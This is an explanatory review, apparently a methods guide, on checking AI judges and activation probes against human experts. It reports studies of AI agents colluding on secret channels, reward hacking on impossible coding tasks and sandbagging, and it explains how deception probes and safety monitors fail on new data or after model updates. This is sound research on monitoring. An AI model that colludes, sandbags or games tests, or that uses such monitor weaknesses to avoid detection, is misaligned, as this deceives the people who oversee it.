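Bloom's 40 validation transcripts cover 12 behaviours, so there are only three or four for each. With four transcripts, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.58 to nearly 1. The validation is therefore evidence of the judge's average performance across a mixture of behaviours, but almost no evidence of how well it does on any one of them.

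The ranking of the judges is also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues point out that the two Claude models probably did best partly because the team had refined the prompts using those models' failures. The people who wrote the judge's instructions were also on the team that labelled the transcripts, so the labels and the judge may reflect an interpretation of each behaviour that outside experts would not share.

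Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, so agreement between judge and human on which transcripts reach 7 matters more than the correlation. When the team sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, the team found no systematic error, only causes such as very technical transcripts and borderline behaviour. This is reassuring for clear cases, but an acting model whose behaviour is mostly borderline would be harder to measure, and a test sample full of clear cases would not reveal that difficulty.

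### Compare the predictor with a held-out rater

Whether a correlation of 0.7 is good depends on how well a human rater would do. A fair comparison leaves out one rater at a time and measures both that rater and the predictor against the consensus of the others.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this for a judge of collusion. In the study, several AI agents share out tasks, and some can talk on a secret channel. GPT-5.4 reads their messages and scores the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. Three people rated the same 36 transcripts on three rubrics, without knowing which condition each transcript came from. Raters judged whether collusion occurred on the simple rubric, whether agents tried to tamper with decisions in other channels on the medium one, and whether they tried or planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate agents in those channels on the complex one. The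 last two columns of the table give a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties.

| Rubric | Agreement among the three raters (alpha) | Judge against two raters | Third rater against the same two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.756 | 0.625 | 0.673 |
| Medium | 0.639 | 0.424 | 0.662 |
| Complex | 0.513 | 0.573 | 0.528 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with the consensus about as well as an individual rater did, because the confidence interval for the difference included zero on all three rubrics. That is reasonable for the simple and complex rubrics, but on the medium rubric the judge's agreement was 0.24 lower than the rater's. With 36 transcripts, a tau of 0.42 is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so even a large shortfall may not be statistically significant, and the medium result does not show that the judge did as well as a rater.

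The team's choice of transcripts probably also helped the judge. They took 12 with low, 12 with medium and 12 with high preliminary judge scores. This is a sensible way to cover the scale, but it makes the sample more spread out than ordinary transcripts would be. Most ordinary transcripts show little sign of collusion when nobody has told the agents to collude, so they would be harder to rank.

### Can the judge take a rater's place?

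To show that a judge is good enough, a test has to put the burden of proof on the judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose such a test for at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out each rater in turn and checks, item by item, whether the judge or the left-out rater agrees with more of the others. If they tie, the item counts in favour of both. The judge "wins" against a rater if

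share of items where the judge does at least as well > share where the rater does at least as well − ε

and the result is statistically significant after a correction for testing several raters. The margin ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. A judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, and Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when the stakes are high. On nine of their ten data sets, at least one of six language models passed with some prompt.

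The margin makes the test easier to pass than its name suggests. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) applied the test to two sets of questions, one of 74 and one of 72, with three graduate students as raters and the margin of 0.15 recommended for skilled raters. With a margin that size, a judge can pass while missing every case of a rare label. Suppose that 10 of 100 transcripts are unsafe and the judge calls all 100 safe. All three clinicians recognise the 10 unsafe transcripts, but each also flags three safe ones by mistake, with no overlap between them.

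This judge does worse than any one clinician on the 10 unsafe transcripts, better on the three that the clinician wrongly flagged, and equally well on the other 87. It does at least as well as the clinician on 90% of transcripts, and the clinician does at least as well as the judge on 97%. Subtracting the margin from the clinician's 97% leaves 82%, which the judge beats with a *p*-value of 0.013 for each clinician. The judge still passes against the whole panel after the correction for three tests, even though it has never detected an unsafe transcript. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for imbalanced labels, and a team that studies rare failures should use it or test the unsafe transcripts separately.

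The original test also needs many ratings from each person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 raters scored only 10 pairs each, which left far too little data to test the judge against any one of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by testing the judge against the panel as a whole. It samples items at random with replacement, draws three human ratings for each, and swaps one of the three for the judge's rating. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap, and repeats the whole procedure 300 times. The judge passes if it increases the panel's disagreement (one minus alpha) by no more than a tenth in at least 95% of the repeats. For example, if three clinicians have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04.

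Because alpha corrects for chance, this version would catch the judge that labels everything safe. In the example above, the clinicians' alpha is 0.74, and replacing one clinician with the judge lowers it to about 0.33.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set. With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95. Some of the increase may be luck, because picking the best of up to five prompts has the same problem as picking the best layer. The test worked as intended on one image data set with known correct labels, where eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human raters passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough.

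Neither test can detect an error that the judge shares with the raters. The newer test also becomes too lenient when the raters barely agree, because the allowed loss grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when the raters' alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### Let raters give more than one answer

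Sometimes people disagree because more than one rating is defensible. For example, if a chatbot gives a user a crisis line number only after several messages, a clinician may think both "safe" and "unsafe" are reasonable labels. Guerdan and colleagues call such tasks *indeterminate*. The clinician must pick one label in a *forced choice*, but with a *response set* she can mark every label she finds reasonable.

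Forcing clinicians to label every transcript safe or unsafe can make a team select the wrong judge. Suppose that, of 100 transcripts, 60 are clearly safe, 10 are clearly unsafe and 30 could be called either, and the clinicians call all 30 safe. Judge A also calls those 30 safe, but it misses four of the clearly unsafe transcripts and flags four of the clearly safe ones. Judge B gets every clear case right but calls the 30 unsafe. Judge A matches the clinicians on 92 transcripts and Judge B on 70, so a team that selects by agreement would choose Judge A.

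| Standard of comparison | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' forced choices | 92% | 70% |
| Any label the clinicians find reasonable | 92% | 100% |
| Hold back whatever could reasonably be called unsafe | 62% | 100% |

Judge A does better on the usual measure only because it resolves doubtful cases the same way the clinicians do. If the hospital wants to hold back every doubtful transcript, judge B is much better. The hospital can't learn this from the forced choices, because they would be the same whether the clinicians found the 30 transcripts doubtful or perfectly safe.

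In the toxic-comment study described earlier, one answer option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Guerdan and colleagues varied their assumption about how often raters who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the usual agreement measure selected the best of the five judges for filtering, Claude Sonnet 3.5. When they assumed 30%, it still selected Sonnet, but Sonnet made the same filtering decision as the raters on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the best judge, Mistral Small.

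The data don't show which percentage is right, so this demonstrates a risk more than an actual mistake. Mistral Small is also an odd winner, because its rate of matching decisions rises from 6% to 100% as the assumed percentage goes from zero to 40%. This suggests that it flags nearly every comment and does well once nearly every comment counts as toxic.

The remedy is to change the rating form while the experts are still available, so that clinicians can mark every rating they consider reasonable or choose "either label is defensible". In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a form with such an option was enough to select judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item on an ambiguous form. Collecting three ratings instead of one also helped more than the choice of agreement measure did. With one rating per item, the allow-or-suppress decision differed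 from that of the full rater population on 30% of items.

### Check judges against people

Human scores are expensive, so some teams report agreement among several AI judges. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and tries to elicit a behaviour from another model. Three open models from different developers then judged the transcripts for sycophancy, compliance with harmful instructions, and *reward hacking*, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the behaviour. The human raters in COLOSSEUM reached 0.51 to 0.76, so these judges look about as reliable as people.

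But judges may agree because they make the same mistakes. If three judges each go by the length of a reply 95% of the time, and length is unrelated to safety, any two of them will agree on about 90% of transcripts while agreeing with the clinicians only by chance. Two judges described in the first section correlated much better with each other than with the human ratings. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no human judgements, so their alpha shows that the three models apply the rubric similarly, but not whether people would apply it the same way.

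In the study's main results, the scores varied widely even though the judges continued to agree. When Grok 4.5 was both the auditor and the acting model, the average reward-hacking score was 4.8 out of 10. It fell to 1.3 when the auditor could look through a real codebase for inspiration, and rose to 9.1 when it could read the acting model's transcripts from a related benchmark. Giving auditors only the abstract of the paper on that benchmark produced most of the increase. The scores therefore depend heavily on how the auditor sets up the scenario, and we can't tell from the judges' agreement which set-up is closest to real use.

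The choice of rubric also affected the results. Slater and colleagues ran a second set of reward-hacking audits and had the same three models score them twice, once on a scale from 1 to 10 and once with another team's yes-or-no rubric. Access to codebases clearly lowered the 1-to-10 scores for three of the four pairs of auditor and acting model, but the effect was not significant with the yes-or-no rubric.

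Low agreement among judges can also be misleading. On how realistic the scenarios were, the three models had an alpha of 0.15 or less, mainly because nearly all the scores fell in a narrow range. Consistent scores from a single judge don't show that the scores are right, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same 50 transcripts five times, and the Claude models hardly ever changed their scores, while GPT-5 often did.

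### Test the choice that the scores will make

In *best-of-N* selection, a chatbot drafts several replies to a message and sends the one that a judge scores highest. The choice depends entirely on differences between replies to the same message, which accounted for only 19% of the variance in Landesberg's reference scores.

Landesberg measured how much of the possible gain a judge achieves:

recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average of random picks) / (average of the best replies − average of random picks)

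Recovery is the share of the gap in average score between random picks and the best responses that the judge's picks close. If random picks average 0.60, the best responses 0.80 and the judge's picks 0.65, recovery is 25%. With GPT-5 as the judge, recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses, but only 0.27 within prompts. One reason for the weak results within prompts is that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score about two thirds of the time.

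On a smaller sample of 500 prompts, all five judges had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

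Easy test items make a judge look better than it is at choosing between similar responses. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the main comparison, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge had become no better at telling the decent responses apart. A test for best-of-N should therefore use responses that are as similar to each other as those the judge will have to choose between.

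In Landesberg's test, corrections that preserve the order of the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery practically unchanged. Asking the judge to compare two responses directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, mostly by eliminating ties. But when the judge compared every pair among four candidates, direct comparison did worse than separate scores once Landesberg accounted for the extra computation.

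The reference scores came with the data set, and Landesberg takes them as given, so these figures don't measure agreement with experts. But the arithmetic applies to any kind of score. If the clinicians' 100 transcripts all come from different conversations, the team can't use them to test whether a predictor would pick the safest of several replies. To test that, the team would have to use its 100 labels differently, for example on four replies to each of 25 messages.

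## Do the predictions hold for new AI systems and new tasks?

A predictor that passes every test on the clinicians' transcripts may still fail a few months later if the models or the task change. If the hospital replaces its chatbot, the judge may make different kinds of errors. If a developer updates the model that supplies the activations, a probe's weights will be applied to different numbers. If the team uses its suicide-risk predictor on conversations about eating disorders, experts may look for different things, and different features of the text may go with a high score.

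### When the chatbot changes

Suppose the clinicians and the AI judge both give chatbot A's transcripts an average score of 6 out of 10, so the fitted correction leaves A's average unchanged. The hospital then switches to chatbot B, which writes warmer replies, and the judge gives warmth too much credit. The judge's average for B is 7, but the clinicians would give it 5.5. After the correction, B still looks one point better than A, although it is half a point worse. More expert scores for A would narrow the confidence interval for B's corrected score without removing this error.

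The relationship between judge scores and reference scores can change because a new system writes different kinds of replies. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) call this a *transport failure* in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. It can happen even if users send the old and new systems the same messages, so comparing the messages would not reveal it.

A correction can also fail when the judge errs exactly as before. Suppose the judge flags 90% of unsafe transcripts and 10% of safe ones, whichever chatbot wrote them. Half of A's transcripts are unsafe, so 90% of the flagged ones are unsafe and 10% of the unflagged ones are. A regression fitted on A learns those two figures. Only 10% of B's transcripts are unsafe, and the judge flags 18% of them. The regression then estimates B's unsafe share as

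0.18 × 0.90 + 0.82 × 0.10 = 0.24

which is more than twice the true figure. The correction by sensitivity and specificity gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80, or 0.10, which is exactly right.

Landesberg and Narayan found the same pattern in Chatbot Arena votes. The first answer won in 51% of their test pairs. When they fitted their regression on data where it won in 30% or 70% of pairs, the estimates were off by 0.14 in one direction or the other, while the average bias of the older sensitivity-specificity correction stayed below 0.007. When the share was the same in both datasets, their regression had a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.032 for the sensitivity-specificity correction. So the correction is safer for a chatbot with a very different failure rate, but it would not work for chatbot B's warm replies, which change the judge's error rates.

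### Checking the correction on each new system

To detect both problems directly, the team can have experts score a small random sample of the new chatbot's transcripts, then subtract the predicted score from the expert score for each transcript. If the correction works for the new chatbot, these differences, or *residuals*, should average zero. For chatbot B they would average −1.5.

Landesberg and Narayan test whether the mean residual differs significantly from zero for each new system, and recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. The table shows what such samples can detect if individual residuals have a standard deviation of 2 points.

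| Fresh expert scores | Shift that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 points |
| 50 | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 0.6 points |
| 200 | 0.4 points |

Fifty scores are more than enough to detect the 1.5-point error for chatbot B, but they would usually be too few to detect an error of half a point, which could still reverse the ranking of two similar chatbots.

In the main experiment, five systems answered 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team fitted the correction on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on the other four systems. It passed for the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a system instructed to give poor, confusing answers, where the mean residual was −0.31. In that case, the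 paper's rule is to either refit the correction with labels from that system or report no absolute score for it.

Landesberg and Narayan still accept the ranking, in which the unhelpful system came last. They give its corrected score as about 0.48, compared with roughly 0.75 for the others. But the correction was −0.31, so the uncorrected score would have to be 0.79, which would have put the worst system near the top. More likely, 0.48 is the uncorrected score and the corrected score is about 0.17.

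This is a limited test of whether corrections work on new chatbots. The three systems that passed are all Llama models, and two of them are the model the correction was fitted on. The one that failed was designed to be bad. The hospital's case, a competent chatbot from another developer with a different style, falls between these. The reference scores also come from a model made by the judge's developer, so the two may share errors that clinicians would notice.

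In a smaller experiment that is closer to ordinary use, GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers to programming problems, with automatic tests of the code as the reference. The mean residual was −0.065, so the corrected scores were on average 6.5 percentage points too high. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to the judge favouring its own output, and advise against letting a model judge itself without such a check.

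The mean residual can be zero even when individual predictions are wrong, because opposite errors cancel. The paper suggests dividing the items into ten groups by predicted score and checking each group, but 100 labels would leave only ten per group. A team that cares about rare dangerous replies would do better to oversample transcripts with low predicted scores and record the sampling probabilities.

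If the team needs only B's average, it can keep the old correction and add the mean residual to the average prediction, which gives the PPI estimate, 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. Landesberg and Narayan mention this option but prefer to withhold the score because the adjustment corrects only the mean, though the mean is all the team needs here. Adding the residual also makes sense when the test is passed, since a test with 50 labels can miss a bias of about half a point.

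### When the reader model changes

A probe fitted to one model can't be applied directly to another with a different architecture, because the models' internal vectors may differ in length and the same position in each vector has no shared meaning. Mukherjee and Sitaram's lens probe could be moved between judges because it uses each layer's preference between two answers instead of the raw vectors, though the results were mixed. In JudgeBreak, even the choice of layer did not carry over between architectures.

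An update to the same model is less drastic because the vectors keep their length, but the direction that separates safe from unsafe transcripts may move. Suppose that in the old model the two classes lie 2 standard deviations apart along one direction, and the probe uses exactly that direction, giving an AUROC of 0.92. If the update turns the direction by 53 degrees, the old probe picks up only 60% of the separation and its AUROC falls to 0.80. A probe refitted to the updated model would again reach 0.92.

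*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study fitted probes to two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that are unsafe rather than just unsafe-sounding. The labels came from existing data sets and templates. It then applied up to twelve updates to each model and tested the original probes on the updated models' activations. Some updates were forms of *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The others used LoRA, with the added weights kept separate, merged into the model, or trained on top of a quantised model (QLoRA).

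| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% of cases | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and it apparently leaves the activations much as they were too. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models, but the percentages are less certain than they look. The 1,680 fine-tuning cases come from only eight fine-tuned models, each tested with four detection tasks, six layers and five versions of the probe. The cases are therefore far from independent, and another set of fine-tuned models could give quite different rates.

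What a probe detected mattered as much as the update. Probes for personal information lost 0.05 or more in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound similar. Duan suggests that a fine-grained property, such as whether a text contains a real phone number, depends on small differences in the activations that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Part of the fine-tuning also trained the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the activations those probes used.

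The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but at a 1% false-positive rate they detected 12 percentage points fewer high-stakes cases. The 12-point figure is noisy because the test set has about 150 negative examples, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false alarms. In a small additional test, probes applied to the model's replies lost more than those applied to the user's prompt (0.082 compared with 0.030).

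### What it takes to repair a probe

Duan tested a repair that needs no labels. The team ran the same texts through the old and updated models, fitted a matrix that converts each new vector into the corresponding old one, and applied the old probe to the converted vectors. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and all 111 met the study's criterion for success.

That criterion is lenient, since the repair need only recover half the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but the reported averages are much better. Repaired probes reached 0.853 to 0.861 for personal information, compared with 0.855 before the update, and 0.954 to 0.958 for harmful requests, compared with 0.951. When the study deliberately mismatched the old and new vectors, the method made the probes much worse, so the matrix has to learn how the activations moved.

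A team with labelled transcripts may not need this method, because updating the reader model doesn't change the transcripts the clinicians scored. The team can run its 100 scored transcripts through the updated model and refit the probe without taking more of the clinicians' time. In a sample of Duan's cases, refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A team that only replays transcripts can also avoid the problem by keeping the old reader model. Similarly, if a provider replaces an AI judge with a new version, the team can rescore the old transcripts with the new judge and refit the correction.

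Old labels are less useful when the updated model is also the acting model, because its replies may fail in new ways. The team therefore has to check a new acting model as well as a new reader. Another problem is that labels for conduct such as lying may depend on what the old model knew.

### From one kind of counselling to another

For new tasks, the best evidence with expert scores comes from assessing people. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, used three kinds of simulated conversation: medical students advising a patient about a tick bite, medical students counselling a vaccine-hesitant parent, and trainee teachers speaking with a parent. Experts gave each student an overall rating from 1 to 5.

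Four judge set-ups, built on three small open models, scored the transcripts. Two scored skills from the experts' own rating forms, such as paraphrasing or acknowledging feelings, and the other two scored general qualities such as clarity. A regression then predicted the expert's overall rating from these scores. Hallmen and André fitted it on two of the sets and tested it on the third, then compared the result with a regression fitted and tested within the third set by cross-validation. The table gives Spearman correlations for the judges alone.

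| Test set | Sessions | Fitted on the other two sets | Fitted on the same set | Reliability reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick bites | 57 | 0.485 | 0.415 | 0.89 |
| Vaccination | 53 | 0.486 | 0.423 | 0.88–0.92 |
| Parents and teachers | 85 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.73 |

The average on new sets was 0.523. Adding measures of voice, gaze and facial expression raised it to 0.533, a difference that could be due to chance.

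The reliability reference is the square root of the agreement between experts, the cap described in the first section. Dividing each correlation by its reference changes how the three results compare, giving about 0.54 for the two medical sets and 0.82 for the teachers. The predictor therefore seems much closer to its limit on the parent–teacher conversations, even though theirs was the only rating form the judges' questions did not quote. These figures are rough because they come from applying a formula for Pearson correlations to ranks, using small, overlapping sets of ratings.

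Surprisingly, ratings from other programmes were more useful than a programme's own, partly because the other two sets together contain more sessions. When Hallmen and André matched the amount of training data, the average for the judges fell from 0.523 to 0.508, still above the 0.466 from fitting on the same set. But when they compared both regressions on identical fifths of the test set, the judges' advantage shrank to 0.006.

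Much of the remaining difference is probably an artefact of cross-validation in small samples. If one fifth contains the best students, the other four have a lower average, so a regression fitted on them predicts lower scores for that fifth. Pooling the five sets of predictions then weakens the correlation. The results therefore support the claim that ratings from elsewhere were about as useful as local ones more than the claim that they were better. Equally useful ratings would still help a programme that has none of its own.

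With the same model and transcripts, the judge's correlation on new sets was 0.418 when it was asked about the skills on the experts' forms and 0.321 when it was asked about general qualities of dialogue. Quoting the forms' descriptions of each score level made almost no difference. A team moving to a new task may therefore gain more from asking the new experts what they look for than from copying their scale word for word.

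However, the predictor was better at ranking students than at reproducing their scores. For students whose true ratings were 2, 3, 4 and 5, the full system's average predictions were 3.28, 3.59, 3.75 and 3.94. If a programme tried to alert tutors to every student rated 2 or lower by applying that threshold to the predictions, it would produce few alerts or none. Tutors could still look first at the students with the lowest predicted scores.

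All three sets came from one university, their rating forms overlap, and Hallmen and André used some expert ratings when they chose the wording of the judges' prompts. The correlations may be lower where these conditions don't hold. For the clinicians, the study makes it plausible that a predictor built for suicide risk could also work for eating disorders if the experts assess similar skills. It does not show that the predictor would work if the new task has dangers the old questions didn't cover, such as advice on losing weight.

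### Essay scores on unfamiliar assignments

Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Activations as Features*, using human-scored school essays from eight assignments. They gave language models the assignment, the essay and an instruction to evaluate one aspect of the essay. They then fitted ridge regression probes to predict the scores on seven assignments and tested them on the eighth.

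The team fitted a separate probe to each *attention head*, one of the parallel units within a layer that pass information between tokens. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 of them. With Qwen3-8B, the best heads reached an average weighted kappa of 0.654 on the new assignments, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier scoring system. But the team picked each best head by its results on the test essays, and says the comparison therefore doesn't show that probes are better. Some heads do carry information that helps predict scores on a new assignment, but this result doesn't show whether anyone could find those heads without first scoring some of the new essays.

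Comparisons within the study are more useful, because every version had the same advantage. Simple linear probes carried over better than small neural networks (for Qwen3-8B, a kappa of 0.654 versus 0.554). A more flexible probe can presumably fit more of the quirks of the seven training assignments.

The reader model's prompt also mattered. With Llama-2-7B, kappa fell from 0.652 to 0.576 when Chi and colleagues left out the assignment, to 0.541 when they left out the instruction to evaluate, and to 0.527 when they left out both. For a new task, changing the question that follows the transcript requires no labels and may help a probe pick up the right information.

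More varied training data did not always help. Dropping one assignment from the training set improved results on four of the seven others, and raised the average for one of them by 6%. The probe directions for the same quality also differed between assignments, especially for topic-dependent qualities such as content. Pooling labels from several tasks can therefore make it harder for a probe to learn the patterns specific to each task.

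### Why deception probes fail on new data

Probes for deception can also generalise poorly to new tasks. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, fitted a probe to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other data sets from Apollo Research's study of deception. GPT-4o supplied the labels. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when a model was asked to confirm its account of insider trading, 0.706 on the model's initial report of the trade, and 0.606 on *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). Bajwa and Poesio's probes for high-stakes situations likewise lost 0.20 or more when moved from synthetic texts to real conversations.

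The activations contained the information that the role-play probe missed, but the probe used the wrong directions. Probes fitted directly on the new data sets reached 0.936 on the insider-trading reports and 0.869 on sandbagging.

For example, suppose two directions separate deceptive from honest replies in the role-play data. The first reflects the theatrical tone of characters who lie, and the two kinds of reply differ along it by 3 standard deviations on average. The second reflects a conflict between the reply and the information encoded in the model, and the average difference along it is 2 standard deviations. If the variation along the two directions is independent, the best probe weights them 3 to 2 and has an AUROC of 0.995.

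In the new data, none of the replies are theatrical, so the first direction adds only noise and the probe's AUROC falls to 0.78. The second direction works as before, and a probe that used it alone would have reached 0.92 on both data sets. If the deceptive replies in the new data are instead 2 standard deviations less theatrical than the honest ones, the original probe's AUROC is 0.35, which means it ranks honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones more often than not.

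Yoo and Skapars tested this explanation by restricting which directions the probe could use. They took the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations varied most, and searched for the subset that worked best on each new data set. The probe's weights still came from the role-play labels. Probes using only 8 to 15 of these components performed nearly as well as probes fitted on the new data.

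| Probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play probe, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe, components a language model rated as general | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play probe, components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe fitted on the new data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row explains the failure more than it fixes it, because choosing the components required labels from the new data. A team with those labels could do slightly better by fitting a new probe. Choosing a dozen components might require fewer labels than fitting a probe, but the study didn't test this.

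The method in the second row needs no labels from the new data. For each component, a language model compared the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described how they differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference would apply elsewhere. The team kept the 19 components rated 6, the highest rating given, in two separate runs. This closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging, where the resulting score of 0.662 would still be of little practical use.

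Two simpler rules for choosing components failed. Keeping the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using all of them, as one would expect if the probe relied on features specific to role-play. Keeping those that best separated the classes in the new data did worse than chance on sandbagging, perhaps because the role-play labels gave some of them the wrong sign. The study covers one model and one training set, at a layer that earlier work had picked because it transferred well, so the share of the gap that can be closed may differ elsewhere.

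### Translation metrics outside the news

Researchers in machine translation met these problems before language models became common judges. Older metrics such as BLEU measure the overlap between a translation and a reference translation. Learned metrics such as COMET are language models fine-tuned on human quality scores, mostly from WMT, an annual evaluation campaign. Learned metrics agreed better with human judgements than the older ones did, and in 2022 WMT's organisers described them as "robust to different domains". But WMT used similar text from year to year, especially news, so the tests resembled the training data.

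In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on biomedical texts. Expert linguists with medical experience made about 25,000 judgements of translations by 21 systems. Correlations with human judgements also depend on how much the translations differ in quality, so the team compared the two kinds of text by measuring each metric's advantage over simple overlap counts. For the fine-tuned metrics, this advantage was much smaller on biomedical texts than on WMT texts, and sometimes negative. Metrics such as BERTScore, which compare texts using a language model's vectors and are not fitted to human scores, showed no such gap. The gap was very large for metrics that prompt a large language model for its assessment, but those models were closed, so the team did not know their training data.

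Further experiments suggest that the narrow range of human scores was responsible. Training the underlying language model on biomedical text improved a metric that was not fitted to human scores, but it did not improve COMET, which is fitted to them. Adding 1,000 biomedical judgements raised COMET's Kendall's tau from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Even before this, COMET was the best metric on biomedical texts, though it had lost much of its advantage there.

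*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) put controlled errors into the reference translations and found that the recent learned metrics XCOMET and MetricX were more robust than their predecessors. But none of the eight metrics tested detected wrong names in the reference, and this error alone reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of translation systems. The study tested errors in the references rather than a move to a new domain, so it doesn't show whether the gap that Zouhar and colleagues found has closed.

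### Which failures can a team predict, and how many new labels does it need?

Duan trained a predictor of how much AUROC each probe would lose after an update to the reader model, using only information available before anyone tested the updated model. On types of update absent from the training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.717 with the actual changes, compared with 0.581 for averages over similar past cases. For a model absent from the training data, the advantage over such averages was small (0.669 compared with 0.643). Most of the predictive power came from simple facts such as the type of update, the probe's target and the layer. A team could get much of the benefit by simply rechecking probes after any fine-tuning, starting with those that detect fine-grained properties.

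Failures on a new chatbot or task are harder to foresee because the warning signs are ambiguous without labels. If the judge's average score is 6 for chatbot A and 7 for chatbot B, B might be better or the judge might overrate it. The most useful advance evidence comes from labels the team already has. If a predictor fitted on two chatbots fails on the third, or one fitted on some kinds of unsafe reply misses the others, it will probably also fail on new chatbots or new kinds of unsafe reply.

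The number of new expert scores needed depends on how much has changed. If the only change is that the judge rates the new chatbot too high by a constant amount, the team can keep the rest of its formula and re-estimate only the constant. With 20 new scores, uncertainty in that constant adds about 5% to the squared error of individual predictions. Refitting a formula with ten inputs on the same 20 scores would add 136%, by the calculation in the second section.

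If the experts now value different things, the team has to re-estimate the weights, because adjusting a constant won't help. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes improved with as few as 32 examples from the new setting. For COMET, a much larger model fitted to finer distinctions, the first 1,000 biomedical judgements gave about 60% of the improvement that 6,000 gave.

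## Do predictions fitted to some experts hold for others?

A predictor can also fail when the chatbots and the task stay the same but different people do the scoring. Suppose another hospital uses the predictor that the clinicians' team fitted to its 100 scored transcripts. If that hospital's clinicians are stricter or care about different things, the predictions will be wrong for them, even on the same transcripts. Several studies of chatbots in health care measured how well experts agree with one another as well as with AI judges, which shows how large such differences can be.

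### Clinicians who trained together

In the suicide-risk study of the VERA-MH benchmark by Bentley and colleagues, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 and the AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians had a lot of help in agreeing, since they practised with the rubric beforehand and the team checked their agreement and gave them feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' shared employer may also have inflated the agreement, and that the results may not hold without such intensive training.

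The rubric was designed for consistency too. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a flow of up to 35 questions, mostly yes-or-no. For each aspect of the chatbot's behaviour, questions about the most harmful failures come first, and the first failure found settles the rating. Belli and colleagues report that this structure made clinicians more consistent with one another and with the AI judge. But every rater in the validation study they cite used the structured form, so the study doesn't show how much the structure helped.

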